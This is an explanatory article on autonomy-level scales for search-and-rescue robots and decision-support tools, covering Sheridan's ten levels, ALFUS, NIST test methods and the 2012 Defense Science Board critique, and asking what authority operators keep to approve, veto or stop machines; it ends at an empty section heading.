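# Levels of autonomy in emergency response: how scales for robots and decision-support tools are defined and used to set operator authority

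## What an autonomy scale is and what authority an operator can hold

A level of autonomy is a step on a scale that grades how much of a task a machine performs without a person. The best-known scale, from 1978, concerned undersea vehicles. People who work in search, rescue and disaster management now speak of levels for ground robots, drones and decision-support tools (software that gathers, analyses or recommends). They use the levels partly to describe machines and partly, often without saying so, to settle operator authority, which is what the person controlling or supervising the machine during an incident is entitled and able to do. The two uses overlap, but describing a machine does not by itself give anyone the right to stop it.

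A tracked robot is in the basement of a collapsed building, and its operator sits outside with a screen and a joystick. The robot reaches a gap in the rubble that may lead to a survivor, but entering it may bring down the slab above. The operator could steer every movement by hand, which is teleoperation, or mark a point on the map and leave the steering to the software. Or the software could propose the gap, wait ten seconds for an objection, and then drive in. The same robot could work in all three ways with the same hardware. They differ in who may decide the next step.

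Robots in service have mostly stayed near the manual end of the scale. Schneider and Wildermuth (2019), in *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark*, reported that search-and-rescue robots were either teleoperated or semi-autonomous, with the person keeping high-level control and the robot handling some low-level functions. They also described two more autonomous robots that were only experimental at the time: one that searches a bounded area and stops to alert its operator when it finds something, and one that covers the whole area first and then delivers a marked map.

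### How a scale is built

The designer of an autonomy scale chooses what varies, divides that quantity into steps and describes each step. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026), for example, defines a scale for robots that fetch and handle things in a kitchen for a user who gives commands through an eye tracker and electrodes that record brain activity. Its levels differ in how detailed the user's instructions must be. At level 1 the user guides the robot's movement, picks out objects and orders each action. At level 2 the user picks a landmark and the robot travels there unaided, while the rest stays much the same. At level 3 the user conveys only a wish, such as a particular drink, and the robot does the moving and handling. The number of levels is also a choice. Since navigation is the main difference between levels 1 and 2, a designer could as reasonably have added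 a level at which only the grasping is automatic.

What a scale measures matters more, because the word "autonomy" covers two quantities. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) calls them self-sufficiency, the degree to which a machine works without outside help, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that cleans a room without assistance is self-sufficient. A Mars rover tightly controlled by NASA engineers has little self-directedness, whatever it could do alone. A machine may score high on one quantity and low on the other. For example, a robot that can find options, select one and carry it out, but does each of these only when a person asks, is fully self-sufficient and has no self-directedness.

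It is possible to measure self-sufficiency without mentioning authority at all. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, take the set of all courses that a robot's behaviour can follow in its environment within a time limit, which they call its behaviour potential (BP), and the subset of those courses that pass through a goal state, its success potential (SP). The ratio of their sizes is the robot's fulfilment:

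fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|

A ratio of 1 means that the robot succeeds from any starting point without help. For example, a thermostat that has to keep a room at or below a set temperature scores 1 if it has enough time and a strong enough air conditioner, although it can do almost nothing else. The score also doesn't show who may turn the machine off, which is a large part of what the operator of a robot in a collapsed building needs to know.

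### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) presented their scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control remote underwater vehicles, including those that search for and recover objects. Fully autonomous vehicles were not yet feasible for such work, and Johnson and colleagues describe the levels as a way to gain some of the benefits of autonomy without them. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale also countered a popular notion of the time that a system was either automated or not.

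*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives the scale in the condensed wording that most readers know. The table paraphrases that wording and adds a right-hand column showing what is left to the person at each level.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decide and act alone |
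| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choose |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Choose, with or against the suggestion |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approve or refuse |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Veto before the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learn of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Ask afterwards |
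| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides | Learn of it if the computer reports it |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

Up to level 4, the operator chooses what to do. The software may list routes through the basement or recommend one, but the operator can take another. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a 2023 review that applies the scale to farm robots, states that at level 4 the person always has the authority to choose a different action. At level 5, the software makes the choice and the operator can only approve or reject it.

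The step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the most important one in the table for emergency work, because it changes what happens when the operator doesn't respond. At level 5 the system waits for the operator's approval, while at level 6 it acts unless the operator objects in time. If the operator has turned away to help a colleague, a robot at level 5 will stay put, but at level 6 it will drive once the time to object runs out.

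From level 7 upwards, the operator has no say before the computer acts. Levels 7, 8 and 9 allow the computer to do the same things and differ only in what the operator is told afterwards. The ten levels are therefore an uneven measure of authority. Three of them (2 to 4) vary the number of options offered and three (7 to 9) vary the reporting, while approval and veto, the two rights people argue about most, get one level each.

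Goodrich and colleagues point out that the levels presuppose that the machine is capable and specify who is responsible for initiating, ending or intervening in what it does. A high level is therefore no evidence that a robot is good at its task, since someone could set a poor robot to level 10.

The condensed list also omits much of the original table, which, according to Johnson and colleagues, ran to three pages. It had one column for the person's functions and another for the computer's, with arrows showing which functions depended on which. The functions were requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it, but none was for stopping it. Yet the original description of level 6 has the computer inform the person "in plenty of time to stop it", which assumes that there is a way to stop the action and that someone is watching.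 The later wording, a restricted time to veto, includes the right to stop the action but drops "plenty of time", so a designer working from the condensed list could set the window at two seconds and still claim level 6.

The scale's original title also limited it to decision making "for a single elemental decisive step". A search of a basement contains many such steps, and the sensible level may differ between them. It might be level 7 for steering round a brick, level 5 for entering an unstable void and level 1 for shifting debris close to a casualty. A robot described only as "level 6" is presumably at that level for a particular task, and the listener has to find out which one. The phrase "fully autonomous" has the same problem. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the driverless vehicles in the DARPA Urban Challenge, an American government competition, which could be fully autonomous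 over a set course but far from it if the task were fetching groceries.

Sheridan did not treat the steps as fixed. His article for air traffic controllers and pilots, *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014), lists nine. Approval and veto are still levels 5 and 6, but the old level 9, where the computer decides whether to report, is gone. In his later book, he adds that the levels in the 1978 report were never meant to guide system design, though critics have faulted them for failing to do so. Some of those critics want designers to abandon levels altogether.

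### Four stages with a level each

Parasuraman and colleagues kept the idea of a range from manual to automatic, but applied it separately to four stages of the work rather than to the system as a whole. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting, and each can have its own level. The 1978 scale dealt mainly with deciding and acting, and barely covered machines that sense or interpret.

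Beer, Fisk and Rogers give examples of each stage in *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*. Radar and infrared goggles help to gather information, and a more automated system at the same stage might also sort that information, for example by ranking aircraft for a controller's attention. The analysis stage covers prediction, summary and the merging of several readings. Software that recommends a diagnosis or a route round bad weather belongs to the decision stage, and an autopilot belongs to the action stage.

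The four settings could differ widely for the robot in the basement. Its thermal camera might scan every room without instruction, and its software might mark a warm shape as a probable casualty, so the first two stages would be highly automated. The software might then suggest a route but leave the choice to the operator, who drives the robot there by hand. A single overall number for this machine would have to be some kind of average, which would not show which decisions the operator can veto. The case for rating each stage separately is even clearer for decision-support tools. A program that flags a likely cardiac arrest during an emergency call may do all of the analysis but take no action itself. It would rate at the bottom of a scale of action, though it may strongly influence what the call-taker does next.

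The model came with a procedure for designers. They choose a provisional level for a function, examine its effects on the people involved, such as their workload and situation awareness (their grasp of what is going on), and adjust the level. They then consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action, and adjust again. Beer and colleagues value the emphasis on the human side but complain that the model gives little idea of what a medium level looks like at any of the stages. This matters for operator authority because approval and veto both fall within the medium levels.

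### Placing a robot on the Beer, Fisk and Rogers scale

Beer and colleagues wanted a scale specifically for robots, and their technical report led to a widely cited article in 2014. They found that existing definitions of robot autonomy disagreed about who sets the goal. One required the operator to assign it, while another had the machine pursue "its own agenda". Their own definition allows both. It describes autonomy as the extent to which a robot can sense its environment, plan on that basis and act to reach a goal it was given or created itself, with little or no external control.

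Sensing, planning and acting then serve as the parts of a task that person and robot may divide. The ten levels in the 2014 article are manual operation, teleoperation, assisted teleoperation, batch processing, decision support, shared control with human initiative, shared control with robot initiative, executive control, supervisory control and full autonomy. The two kinds of shared control differ over who opens the conversation. With human initiative the operator watches and steps in when the robot is in difficulty; with robot initiative the robot asks for help. (Elsewhere in robotics "shared control" usually has a narrower meaning: a person and a machine both contribute to the same action at the same time.)

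Placing a robot on the scale starts with the task and the environment. Goodrich and colleagues summarise the method as identifying the tasks, determining which components the robot will and can perform, and creating a means for a person to influence it. Suppose the task is to search a dark basement for casualties, over loose rubble. The robot and the operator both sense, because the robot maps as it goes and the operator watches the video. The operator plans by picking the next room, and the robot acts by driving there. This combination is batch processing. If the software also drew up possible search plans and the operator picked one, the robot would move up to decision support.

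Once a robot has been assigned a level, a designer can use the framework's human, robot and task variables, such as trust, workload, reliability and the criticality of the task, to judge whether that level suits the job. A robot may be able to work at a level that its operators would find unmanageable. ALFUS, a US government framework, includes the difficulty of the mission and of the environment in the rating itself.

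In another ten-level scale, which Endsley and Kaber published in 1999 and Beer and colleagues reproduce, a level's rank can be a loose guide to the operator's rights. At level 6, the automation selects an option and executes it if the person consents, but the person may substitute another option or invent one. At level 7, the person makes the selection but must choose from the automation's options and can no longer invent one. Readers therefore need the level's description, not just its number, to judge whether the operator has gained or lost authority.

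### In the loop and on the loop

Much writing on automation uses fewer terms. A human is in the loop if the action needs a person's decision or approval, and on the loop if the action goes ahead unless a supervising person intervenes. On the condensed 1978 scale, the operator is in the loop at levels 1 to 5 and on the loop at level 6.

Level 7 is harder to place because the computer informs the person after it has begun, and whether a supervisor can still intervene depends on the action. If a robot reports "driving to the north wall", the supervisor can halt it on the way, as a person on the loop is supposed to do. If it reports having pulled out a beam, it is too late to stop the action. The two phrases also don't specify how much time a supervisor has, so a half-second window and a half-hour window both count as "on the loop". Sheridan objects to the debate about staying in the loop on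 similar grounds. He writes that the choice is not binary and that the real question is which level of automation to invoke.

### Five questions about authority

Neither the levels nor the loops cover everything an operator may be authorized to do. Five questions give a fuller account and a working basis for comparing all the cases that follow. They are not part of any published scale.

1. Who starts an action?
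2. Who must approve it?
3. Who can stop or override it?
4. Who can change the level of autonomy?
5. Who sets limits in advance?

The 1978 scale covers the second question well and the others in part. It is based on the assumption that the person starts the activity, as Johnson and colleagues infer from the fact that only the human column contains requests. In an emergency, a sensor or an incoming call may start it instead. The third question covers both stopping and overriding because both reverse a decision of the machine, but they are different acts. Stopping the robot halts it where it is, while overriding it replaces the action it chose with another. On an unstable slab, the operator may badly need to override the robot, since a halted robot still weighs on the slab.

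The fourth question is who or what can change the division of authority. Sheridan distinguishes adaptable automation, whose settings a person must change, from adaptive automation, which changes its own behaviour in response to a measure such as speed or traffic. Adaptive automation is meant to relieve an overloaded operator, but he doubts that anyone can measure workload quickly and reliably enough to trigger the change, and he asks how long the automation should wait before taking control. On some scales, intervening also changes the level. On Endsley and Kaber's scale, a supervisor who intervenes at level 9 drops the system to level 5, decision support, where the person makes the selections. An operator who intervenes to correct one turn may then have to make every later choice too.

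Limits set in advance are a form of authority that is easy to overlook because nobody seems to be exercising it. Someone draws the boundary of the search area, forbids the robot to touch debris, or sets the battery charge at which it must turn back. These limits apply at every level of autonomy, and the person who set them may be a manager or manufacturer far from the incident.

*Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 paper on clinical robots, proposes a similar list for medicine. It recommends that reports on a system state who sets goals, who approves high-risk actions, who overrides the system and who remains accountable, as well as what the robot and its software can do, so that a single label does not hide differences in human oversight.

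### Being entitled to intervene and being able to

Each of the five questions can refer either to what the rules or the design permit an operator to do or to what the operator can actually do at the moment it matters. A stop button, for example, permits the operator to stop the system, but whether they can use it effectively depends on time, information and, for a remote robot, a working link.

*Research Needs for Human Factors* (National Research Council, 1983) described jobs in which automation leaves people with very high responsibility and very little to do. These supervisors rarely need to act, cannot predict when they will have to, and may then have only seconds or minutes to do so. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined the problems that follow when designers automate the ordinary work and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. Switching the machine off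 does not solve these problems because, as Sheridan observes, it takes time to work out what has gone wrong and recover control, sometimes much more than the designers expected. A veto window therefore has to be long enough for the operator to drop another task, look, understand and decide, as well as press the button.

Sheridan uses the 2013 crash of Asiana flight 214 to show why an operator with authority also needs information. The crew approached San Francisco too high. The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that began a climb, disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This last action put the automatic throttle into a mode in which it no longer controlled airspeed, and none of the three people watching noticed. The aircraft slowed and sank. The crew tried to climb away at 100 feet, but it was too late, and the aircraft struck the seawall. They had the authority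 to add thrust but did not know what level of automation they were working with. An operator may also have the facts on the screen and fail to use them because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Schneider and Wildermuth hold that a rescue robot needs a continuous connection to its operator regardless of its degree of autonomy. The connection must carry commands to the robot and video or status data back, with little delay and normally at high bandwidth. They also report that reliable radio is very hard to achieve inside buildings, in metal structures and under high radiation, where the robots are most useful. A cable avoids the radio problem but snags on the rubble.

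A broken link affects the rights in the 1978 table differently. At level 5, the robot needs the operator's approval to act, so it waits. A casualty may die during the delay, but the robot does nothing that the operator has not agreed to. At level 6, the operator can veto an action within a set time, but a veto cannot get through a broken link, so the robot proceeds as if the operator had no objection. Designers can program the robot to treat a lost signal as a refusal, which is a limit set in advance. Limits like this, stored on the robot, are the only form of authority that still works when the operator cannot reach it.

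### Command at the incident

The operator also works inside an organisation that divides authority among its members. Emergency services generally give one person, the incident commander, overall responsibility for the response. In the American Incident Command System, the commander may set up sections for operations, planning, logistics, and finance and administration, each with its own chief. On a large incident, several agencies can share command. British services separate strategic, tactical and operational command, often called gold, silver and bronze. In both systems, orders pass down a chain of command and reports pass up it, and each supervisor directs a limited number of people.

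The robot's operator is rarely the incident commander. Schneider and Wildermuth note that search-and-rescue robots work as part of human rescue teams, and the operator is normally a specialist in such a team who answers to its leader. The commander decides whether anyone or anything enters a building and when everyone must leave, while the operator decides how the robot moves within those orders. An autonomy scale has one column for "the human" and does not distinguish the operator from the commander.

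The right to approve an action may therefore belong to someone who has no screen. If the software proposes to push through a partition and, under the rules, only the commander may approve this, the operator has to describe the scene by radio and wait for an answer. A ten-second veto window that is long enough for the operator would close before the commander had heard the question.

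## The ALFUS framework and its use for rescue robots

The Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems framework (ALFUS) is a US government method for describing how autonomous a robot is. It rates the difficulty of the robot's task and surroundings as well as its need for human help. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, sponsored the group that wrote it, with funding from the Department of Homeland Security. People from more than 20 military and civilian government organisations attended the first workshop in July 2003. Several agencies already had their own autonomy scales, and the group wanted common terms and measurements.

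*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) presents the models the group had produced after 17 workshops. The framework was meant for all kinds of unmanned vehicles, but much of the early work served Future Combat Systems, an army programme with the largest family of military robots then expected to become more autonomous. The military influence shows in the paper's list of what makes a mission complex, which includes adversaries, ammunition and rules of engagement. A rescue team would have to remove these items before using the list.

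The group began by defining "levels of autonomy" and later renamed its central idea "contextual autonomous capability". This describes a robot by the missions it can perform, the environments in which it can perform them, and how independently of people it can do so. The group kept "level of autonomy" for the robot's independence only.

### Three axes and their metrics

ALFUS has three axes, each with its own metrics: mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence. It includes the first two because, as Huang and colleagues argue, human involvement means little without the task and the setting. Their example is a washing machine, which needs no help during a wash. A scale that counted only human involvement would rank it above a rescue robot whose operator steps in twice an hour.

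The mission metrics fall into four groups. Tasking metrics cover how many layers of subtasks a mission breaks down into, how many decisions it involves and how uncertain those decisions are. Collaboration metrics cover the level at which robots work together and the data they share. Planning metrics include the percentage of the mission that the robot can perform without a plan made beforehand. Situation awareness metrics cover how much of its surroundings the robot understands and whether it can project future events as well as register current ones.

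For the environment, the central measure is what Huang and colleagues call the solution ratio:

environmental complexity = possible choices / correct choices

A robot surrounded by miles of flat, harmless fields can go anywhere, so every choice is correct and the ratio of possible choices to correct ones is 1. If no choice is correct, the ratio is infinite. In a hypothetical collapsed basement where a robot can set off in eight directions and only two lead past the debris, the ratio is 8/2, or 4.

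The ratio does not measure how hard a correct choice is to carry out. A railway line and a tunnel through rubble both have a ratio of 1, because the only way forward is the right one. The group therefore added five grades of difficulty, from open space to a passage beyond the robot's physical capability. A bridge only 5 per cent wider than the robot, for example, counts as "highly restrictive". Other environmental metrics measure how quickly the surroundings change and how many of their features the robot can recognise.

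Human independence has five main metrics:

- how far the robot can start and manage communication with people
- the time the operator spends interacting with the robot, as a share of mission time
- the portion of the mission plan that people prepare
- the kind of instruction the operator gives, from assigning a whole mission down to controlling individual motors
- the operator's workload

An operator who spends 12 minutes of a 40-minute search interacting with the robot has an intervention ratio of 30 per cent. The group also considered adding Sheridan's ten levels as a metric called "robotic independence", but had not decided whether to do so.

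### From scores to levels

To rate a robot, the evaluators choose the relevant metrics and give each a weight. They break the mission into subtasks, score the lowest-level ones and average the results upwards until they have one score for each axis. An ordinary weighted average would be:

axis score = sum of (weight × metric score) / sum of weights

The worked example in the 2007 volume follows a different rule. A subtask called "move to standoff position" scores 6 on one metric and 8 on another, with weights of 1 and 1.2. Huang and colleagues divide the weighted total by the number of metrics, so the result is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. Dividing by the sum of the weights would give about 7.1. Under the rule in the example, two perfect scores of 10 would average 11. The group had not decided whether the weights should add up to a fixed total. Until it had guidelines, it allowed only weights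 of zero, for irrelevant metrics, and one.

For people who need a simpler description, the group also drafted a summary scale from 0 to 10. The human-independence part reads, in paraphrase:

| Level | The operator's part | Time spent interacting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Controls the robot remotely | No figure given |
| 1–3 | Makes the decisions and gives waypoints | 66–95% |
| 4–6 | Approves decisions and gives tactical goals | 36–65% |
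| 7–9 | Gives strategic goals and receives reports | 6–35% |
| 10 | Does almost nothing, though the robot may negotiate with people | Close to 0% |

A second approach starts from the capabilities that make up autonomy: sensing, perceiving, analysing, communicating, planning, deciding and acting. It has five reference levels. At "remote control or teleoperation", a person directly controls all seven capabilities. At "human lead", the person controls more of them than the robot does. At "shared", the two contribute equally. At "UMS lead" (unmanned system lead), the robot controls more, and at "fully autonomous", the robot controls them all.

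Huang and colleagues suggest that "shared" cover a band from 45 to 55 per cent, though each programme may choose another. They leave open how to measure the capabilities, so it is unclear what 45 per cent of such a mixture would be. For example, if the operator makes one decision and the robot does an hour of sensing, someone has to judge how much each contribution counts.

Programmes may also insert levels between the five. The volume gives one set of eight levels, which separates remote control from teleoperation and adds "human directed" and "UMS directed". Another set has eleven, including "advanced human guided" and "human delegated". The steps need not be equal in size, and "shared" need not fall in the middle. This flexibility helps a programme write its own specifications, but it makes ALFUS less useful as a common language. A fire service comparing two robots at "level 6" would first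 have to find out whether their makers had used the same set.

### A worked example with two rubble-search robots

The following scores are invented. Robot A plans its own search, but its operator has to steer it over difficult ground. Robot B follows a route the operator has drawn and handles rubble well. All scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score on the human-independence metrics means less human involvement.

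| Invented score | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: intervention time | 4 | 8 |
| Independence: planning | 8 | 2 |
| Independence: communication | 6 | 5 |
| **Human independence, all weights 1** | **6.0** | **5.0** |
| **Human independence, planning weight 0** | **5.0** | **6.5** |
| Mission complexity | 9 | 3 |
| Environmental complexity | 3 | 7 |

If all three independence metrics count, Robot A is more independent than Robot B. But if the rescue service's planners draw every search route for either robot, the robot's own planning is irrelevant and gets a weight of zero, which puts Robot B ahead. The ranking reverses even when the only weights used are zero and one, which the group already allowed.

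Combining the three axes into a single index creates another opportunity for reversal. With the original independence scores of 6 and 5 and equal weights for the axes, Robot A scores (9 + 3 + 6) / 3 = 6 and Robot B scores (3 + 7 + 5) / 3 = 5. A team that works mainly in collapsed buildings might reasonably double the weight of the environment:

Robot A = (9 + 2 × 3 + 6) / 4 = 5.25

Robot B = (3 + 2 × 7 + 5) / 4 = 5.5

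Robot B now ranks higher only because the weights changed. The weights reflect the buyer's priorities, so a published ranking is of little use to a team with different priorities.

Averages can also hide a serious weakness. Huang, in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, a set of slides about the framework, warns that high scores on other measures could lift a system to level 7 on mission complexity despite very poor latency (delay). One alternative is to take the lowest score, which gives more assurance but may impose excessive and costly requirements. In the invented example, taking the lowest score across the three axes would give both robots a 3, Robot A because it struggles on rubble and Robot B because it can manage only simple missions. The team would learn that each robot has a weakness but not what it is.

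### Problems the group admitted

The ALFUS group considered the single index over-simplified and greyed it out in its diagram. Huang and colleagues give the example of three robots whose scores for mission, environment and independence are 5, 5 and 5; 2, 5 and 8; and 7, 2 and 6. Each robot's scores add up to 15, but the group did not know whether that total meant anything. Keeping the axes separate avoids this problem but leaves several others.

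The axes overlap. A mission takes place in some environment, so a rubble pile may be part of the task as well as the setting. Unless evaluators agree on where it belongs, they may variously count it under the mission, the environment or both. The group considered merging the mission and environment axes but kept them separate. Its members also disagreed about whether a mission becomes more or less complex when people do more of it.

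Many of the scales depend on judgement. Workload could be rated low, medium or high, but the group had not defined those levels. Huang and colleagues wonder whether to measure it by the number of screens the operator uses, the number of mouse clicks, or the time the operator can look away. They also note that different evaluators may judge the same workload differently. Several environmental measures had no scale.

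It was also unclear whether a site's difficulty should be scored relative to the robot. A large ground robot can cross wide ditches but not narrow bridges, so the same site may be easy for it and hard for a smaller robot, or the reverse. Scoring sites relative to the robot makes it difficult to use one grade for every machine, but a single grade may be a poor guide to what a particular robot can do there.

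The group acknowledged these gaps in the first version and expected to continue its work. According to Huang's slides, it became a committee of SAE, an engineering standards organisation, in January 2008.

### What ALFUS offers search and rescue

The 2007 volume describes urban search and rescue mainly in terms of the environment. Before sending a team to a collapsed building, a decision maker needs to know whether responders can reach the victims and whether the structure is stable. Mud, snow and hazardous materials also matter. Huang and colleagues suggest assigning environmental-complexity levels to such conditions and then certifying robots for use at those levels. A team facing a flooded basement could then choose a robot certified for the appropriate level.

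The idea is sensible, but the environmental axis was not developed enough to support it. A draft list of soil types included sand, clay, gravel and mud, but a light robot may cross clay easily until heavy rain makes even simple manoeuvres almost impossible. The group had no formulas for combining factors such as soil and weather. Its account of rescue is also short and includes no ratings of actual robots or buildings. Meanwhile, NIST was building test arenas with adjustable difficulty, which offered a more direct way to find out what a robot could do.

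### A share of the work is not a right to intervene

ALFUS has a more basic limitation than its unfinished scales when it is used to set operator authority. Its human-independence axis measures how much work people do, which can differ greatly from how much they are allowed to decide.

Suppose a robot searches for an hour on its own and stops once to ask whether it may push through a partition. The operator takes ten seconds to answer. Interaction takes up about 0.3 per cent of the mission, which belongs near level 10 on the summary scale. But the operator has approved a decision, which is characteristic of levels 4 to 6. The two levels differ because even an important approval may take very little time. Conversely, an operator could spend most of a mission identifying objects in the robot's pictures, which would lower the robot's independence score, yet have no way to stop the robot.

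The communication metric ranks a robot that asks for approval above one that only offers a set of options and below one that knows whom to contact. This measures how well the robot communicates but doesn't establish whether it must wait for an answer.

Huang and colleagues list "authority hierarchy" among the things that make a mission complex. If only the incident commander may approve entry into an unstable void, the mission is harder for the robot and its operator, and the complexity score may rise, but the score would not show who has that authority.

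The group recognised that authority needed separate treatment. Huang's (2008) terminology volume, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, includes a five-step "level of operator authority" among the matters still under discussion. At level 1 a person receives the robot's images or data indirectly, and at level 2 directly. Level 3 adds control of its sensors and equipment, level 4 adds control of its movement, and level 5, which applies to aircraft, adds control from take-off to landing. A fire officer watching relayed drone video would be at level 1 and a pilot with full control would be at level 5, regardless of how much of the flying the software did. Huang notes that levels of control "do not necessarily directly correspond to Levels of Autonomy".

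These authority levels show which parts of the machine a person may command, but they don't separate approval from veto. Someone had proposed dividing semi-autonomous operation into "by permission", where the robot apparently waits for consent, and "by exception", where it apparently proceeds unless somebody objects. Huang records that this might be too much detail for a list of operating modes but could be very useful for describing how human interaction affects autonomy. The proposal remained unresolved, so "semi-autonomous" covers both level 5 and level 6 of the 1978 scale.

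The operator's right to stop a robot is clearer. In the 2008 terminology, an emergency stop is an operator's command that cuts power to all moving functions and overrides every other control. The robot stays stopped until the operator resets it. The command is the same at every autonomy level but varies with the type of machine, since cutting power to a drone in flight would make it fall. Huang reports disagreement even about whether ground vehicles should stop at once or as safely as possible, because they may need power to brake or steer.

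ALFUS only partly defines the rest of the operator's authority. An operator or another system may assign the mission, so a person need not start the action. The robot's autonomy level may vary during a mission, within the limits of its design, but the framework does not specify who may change it. Safety margins belong in the mission goals, so whoever writes those goals can set limits in advance.

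The terminology separates the people involved more clearly than the 1978 table does. A supervisor directs one or more robots at mission level and can assign an operator to help a robot in difficulty. Huang gives a commander as an example of someone who only supervises. Their relationship resembles that of an incident commander and a robot operator, although the definitions don't specify whose decision prevails if they disagree.

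### From responders' requirements to standard tests

NIST and the Department of Homeland Security ran a separate programme of physical tests for rescue robots. *Statement of Requirements for Urban Search and Rescue Robot Performance Standards* (Messina, Jacoff and colleagues, 2005) describes how it began. At three workshops between November 2004 and February 2005, responders from the National Guard and from twenty of the Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) urban search-and-rescue task forces explained what they needed from a robot. At the time, rescue robots had no standard tests or performance measures.

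The responders chose reconnaissance and primary search as the most important jobs for robots. To keep the discussion concrete, they considered robots entering through a 2-inch bore hole, a 24-inch triangular hole or a doorway, or from the air. They proposed requirements, ways to measure them and values that would be useful in the field. They also voted on which requirements applied to which kinds of robot and deployment, and Messina and colleagues used the votes to select the first requirements for testing.

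Huang and Messina worked on both this statement and ALFUS. At a meeting in December 2005, ASTM International (2005), an organisation that publishes technical standards, distributed the ALFUS terminology together with the rescue requirements, by then over 100. Standards writers based their work on the requirements. *Urban Search and Rescue Robot Performance Standards* (Jacoff and Messina, 2007) describes an exercise at a FEMA training site in Maryland where responders operated more than twenty different robots. The exercise included candidate tests of communications, mobility, sensors and human-robot interaction.

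The tests avoid much of the argument about weights because each covers one basic task. A robot crosses a gap, climbs stairs or searches an area, and the testers repeat the trial to measure how reliably it succeeds. They can make the obstacle harder or turn off the lights to find the robot's limit. NIST's *Performance of Emergency Response Robots* explains that the tests don't set a passing standard for any particular mission. Each emergency service can combine 10 to 20 of them to describe its own needs and decide what score is good enough. The service still has to set priorities, but it can see the result of each test.

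These results depend on the operator as well as the robot. NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2022) expresses mission success as robot capabilities plus the remote operator's proficiency. FEMA found that some robots needed well-trained operators while others were easy to use, according to AFCEA's *DHS, NIST Standards for Rescue Robots Gain Momentum*.

The tests can therefore help determine who should be allowed to operate a robot. NIST compares a certified level of proficiency to a driving licence, which an incident commander can trust when operators arrive from another service. Certification may help someone get permission to fly a drone at an incident, but it doesn't give them the right to overrule the commander or the software.

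By September 2025, NIST had developed more than 50 test methods for ground, aerial and aquatic robots, and more than 20 had become standards. Nearly all the published standards were for ground robots. NIST listed only one published test for drones, which measures endurance, while others were still in draft. The draft drone tests also have five levels, but these grade the aircraft's capability and the pilot's skill in increasingly difficult surroundings rather than autonomy.

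NIST names autonomy as a category of test, alongside mobility, dexterity and radio communication, but its list of published ground-robot standards has no heading for it. ASTM International's *Standard Terminology for Evaluating Response Robot Capabilities* (2024) still gives remote operation from a safe distance as a key feature of response robots. However, SDM's *Proposed ASTM Intl Test Methods for Robots Will Support Bomb Squads*, a trade-press report, described plans to measure the reliability of "assistive and autonomous behaviors". RoboCup (2021), an international robotics competition, included a separate group of autonomous mobility tests in its plan for that year's rescue league.

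At least one standard still cites ALFUS in its notes. ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Emergency Response Robot Capabilities* measures radio range without a line of sight. It notes that responders may want more autonomy than teleoperation provides, to reduce their workload, and refers readers to the 2007 ALFUS volume. It does not set a minimum autonomy level for robots.

Even a test for remotely operated machines can reveal a limit on the operator's authority. ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Aerial Response Robot Capabilities* (2025) measures how well a drone lands and takes off on uneven ground or near obstructions. Its scope includes the possibility that the drone's built-in safety checks will prevent it from landing or taking off. A pilot may therefore have the commander's permission to land on a rubble pile but be unable to do so because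 of limits set by the manufacturer.

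## The 2012 call to stop using levels of autonomy

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the US Department of Defense stop using levels of autonomy. The Board advises the Secretary of Defense, and its recommendations are not binding. Robin Murphy, a disaster-response roboticist at Texas A&M University, and James Shields of the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory co-chaired the task force that wrote the report. The department had asked the task force in 2010 to look for ways to use autonomy more aggressively. The task force found that the department was neglecting capabilities that already worked, such as automated landing and automatic return to base after a lost link, and saw the debate over levels as an obstacle.

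### The task force's objections

The task force reviewed many of the studies of levels that the department had funded and found them of little help to designers. Its main complaint was that levels focus attention on the computer. A team trying to reach the next level asks what else the software could do, instead of what the operator and the software can achieve together. According to the Defense Science Board, this habit had produced brittle designs, which perform well in expected conditions and badly in others, and the services needed extra people to compensate. Services, and even groups within one service, had also spent time and money reconciling competing definitions.

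The task force blamed developers for how they used Sheridan's levels more than it blamed Sheridan. It said he had offered the levels as a way to describe what the person and the machine are doing at a given moment in a mission. Developers treated them as a roadmap, as if a vehicle stayed at one level throughout and each level were harder to build than the one below. In practice, a system performs several functions at once, some with a person in the loop and some without, so it can be at more than one level at the same time.

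Another worry was that a scale with "full autonomy" at the top encourages commanders to imagine machines that nobody controls. The task force replied that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is, because people supervise every system to some degree. This is only partly reassuring, because some of that control consists of limits that designers write into the software, which are little help to an operator who wants to stop the robot now.

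It is hard to tell how much of the brittleness came from using levels. The task force based its view on studies and briefings, and it named other causes too, above all the rush to get unmanned systems into two wars with too little training and support. It also kept part of the idea it rejected, describing autonomy as a continuum from complete human control to the delegation of many functions under high-level oversight. Although a continuum has no steps, it is still a single scale, so it cannot represent a robot that steers itself while a person makes every decision about its cargo.

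### The framework offered in place of levels

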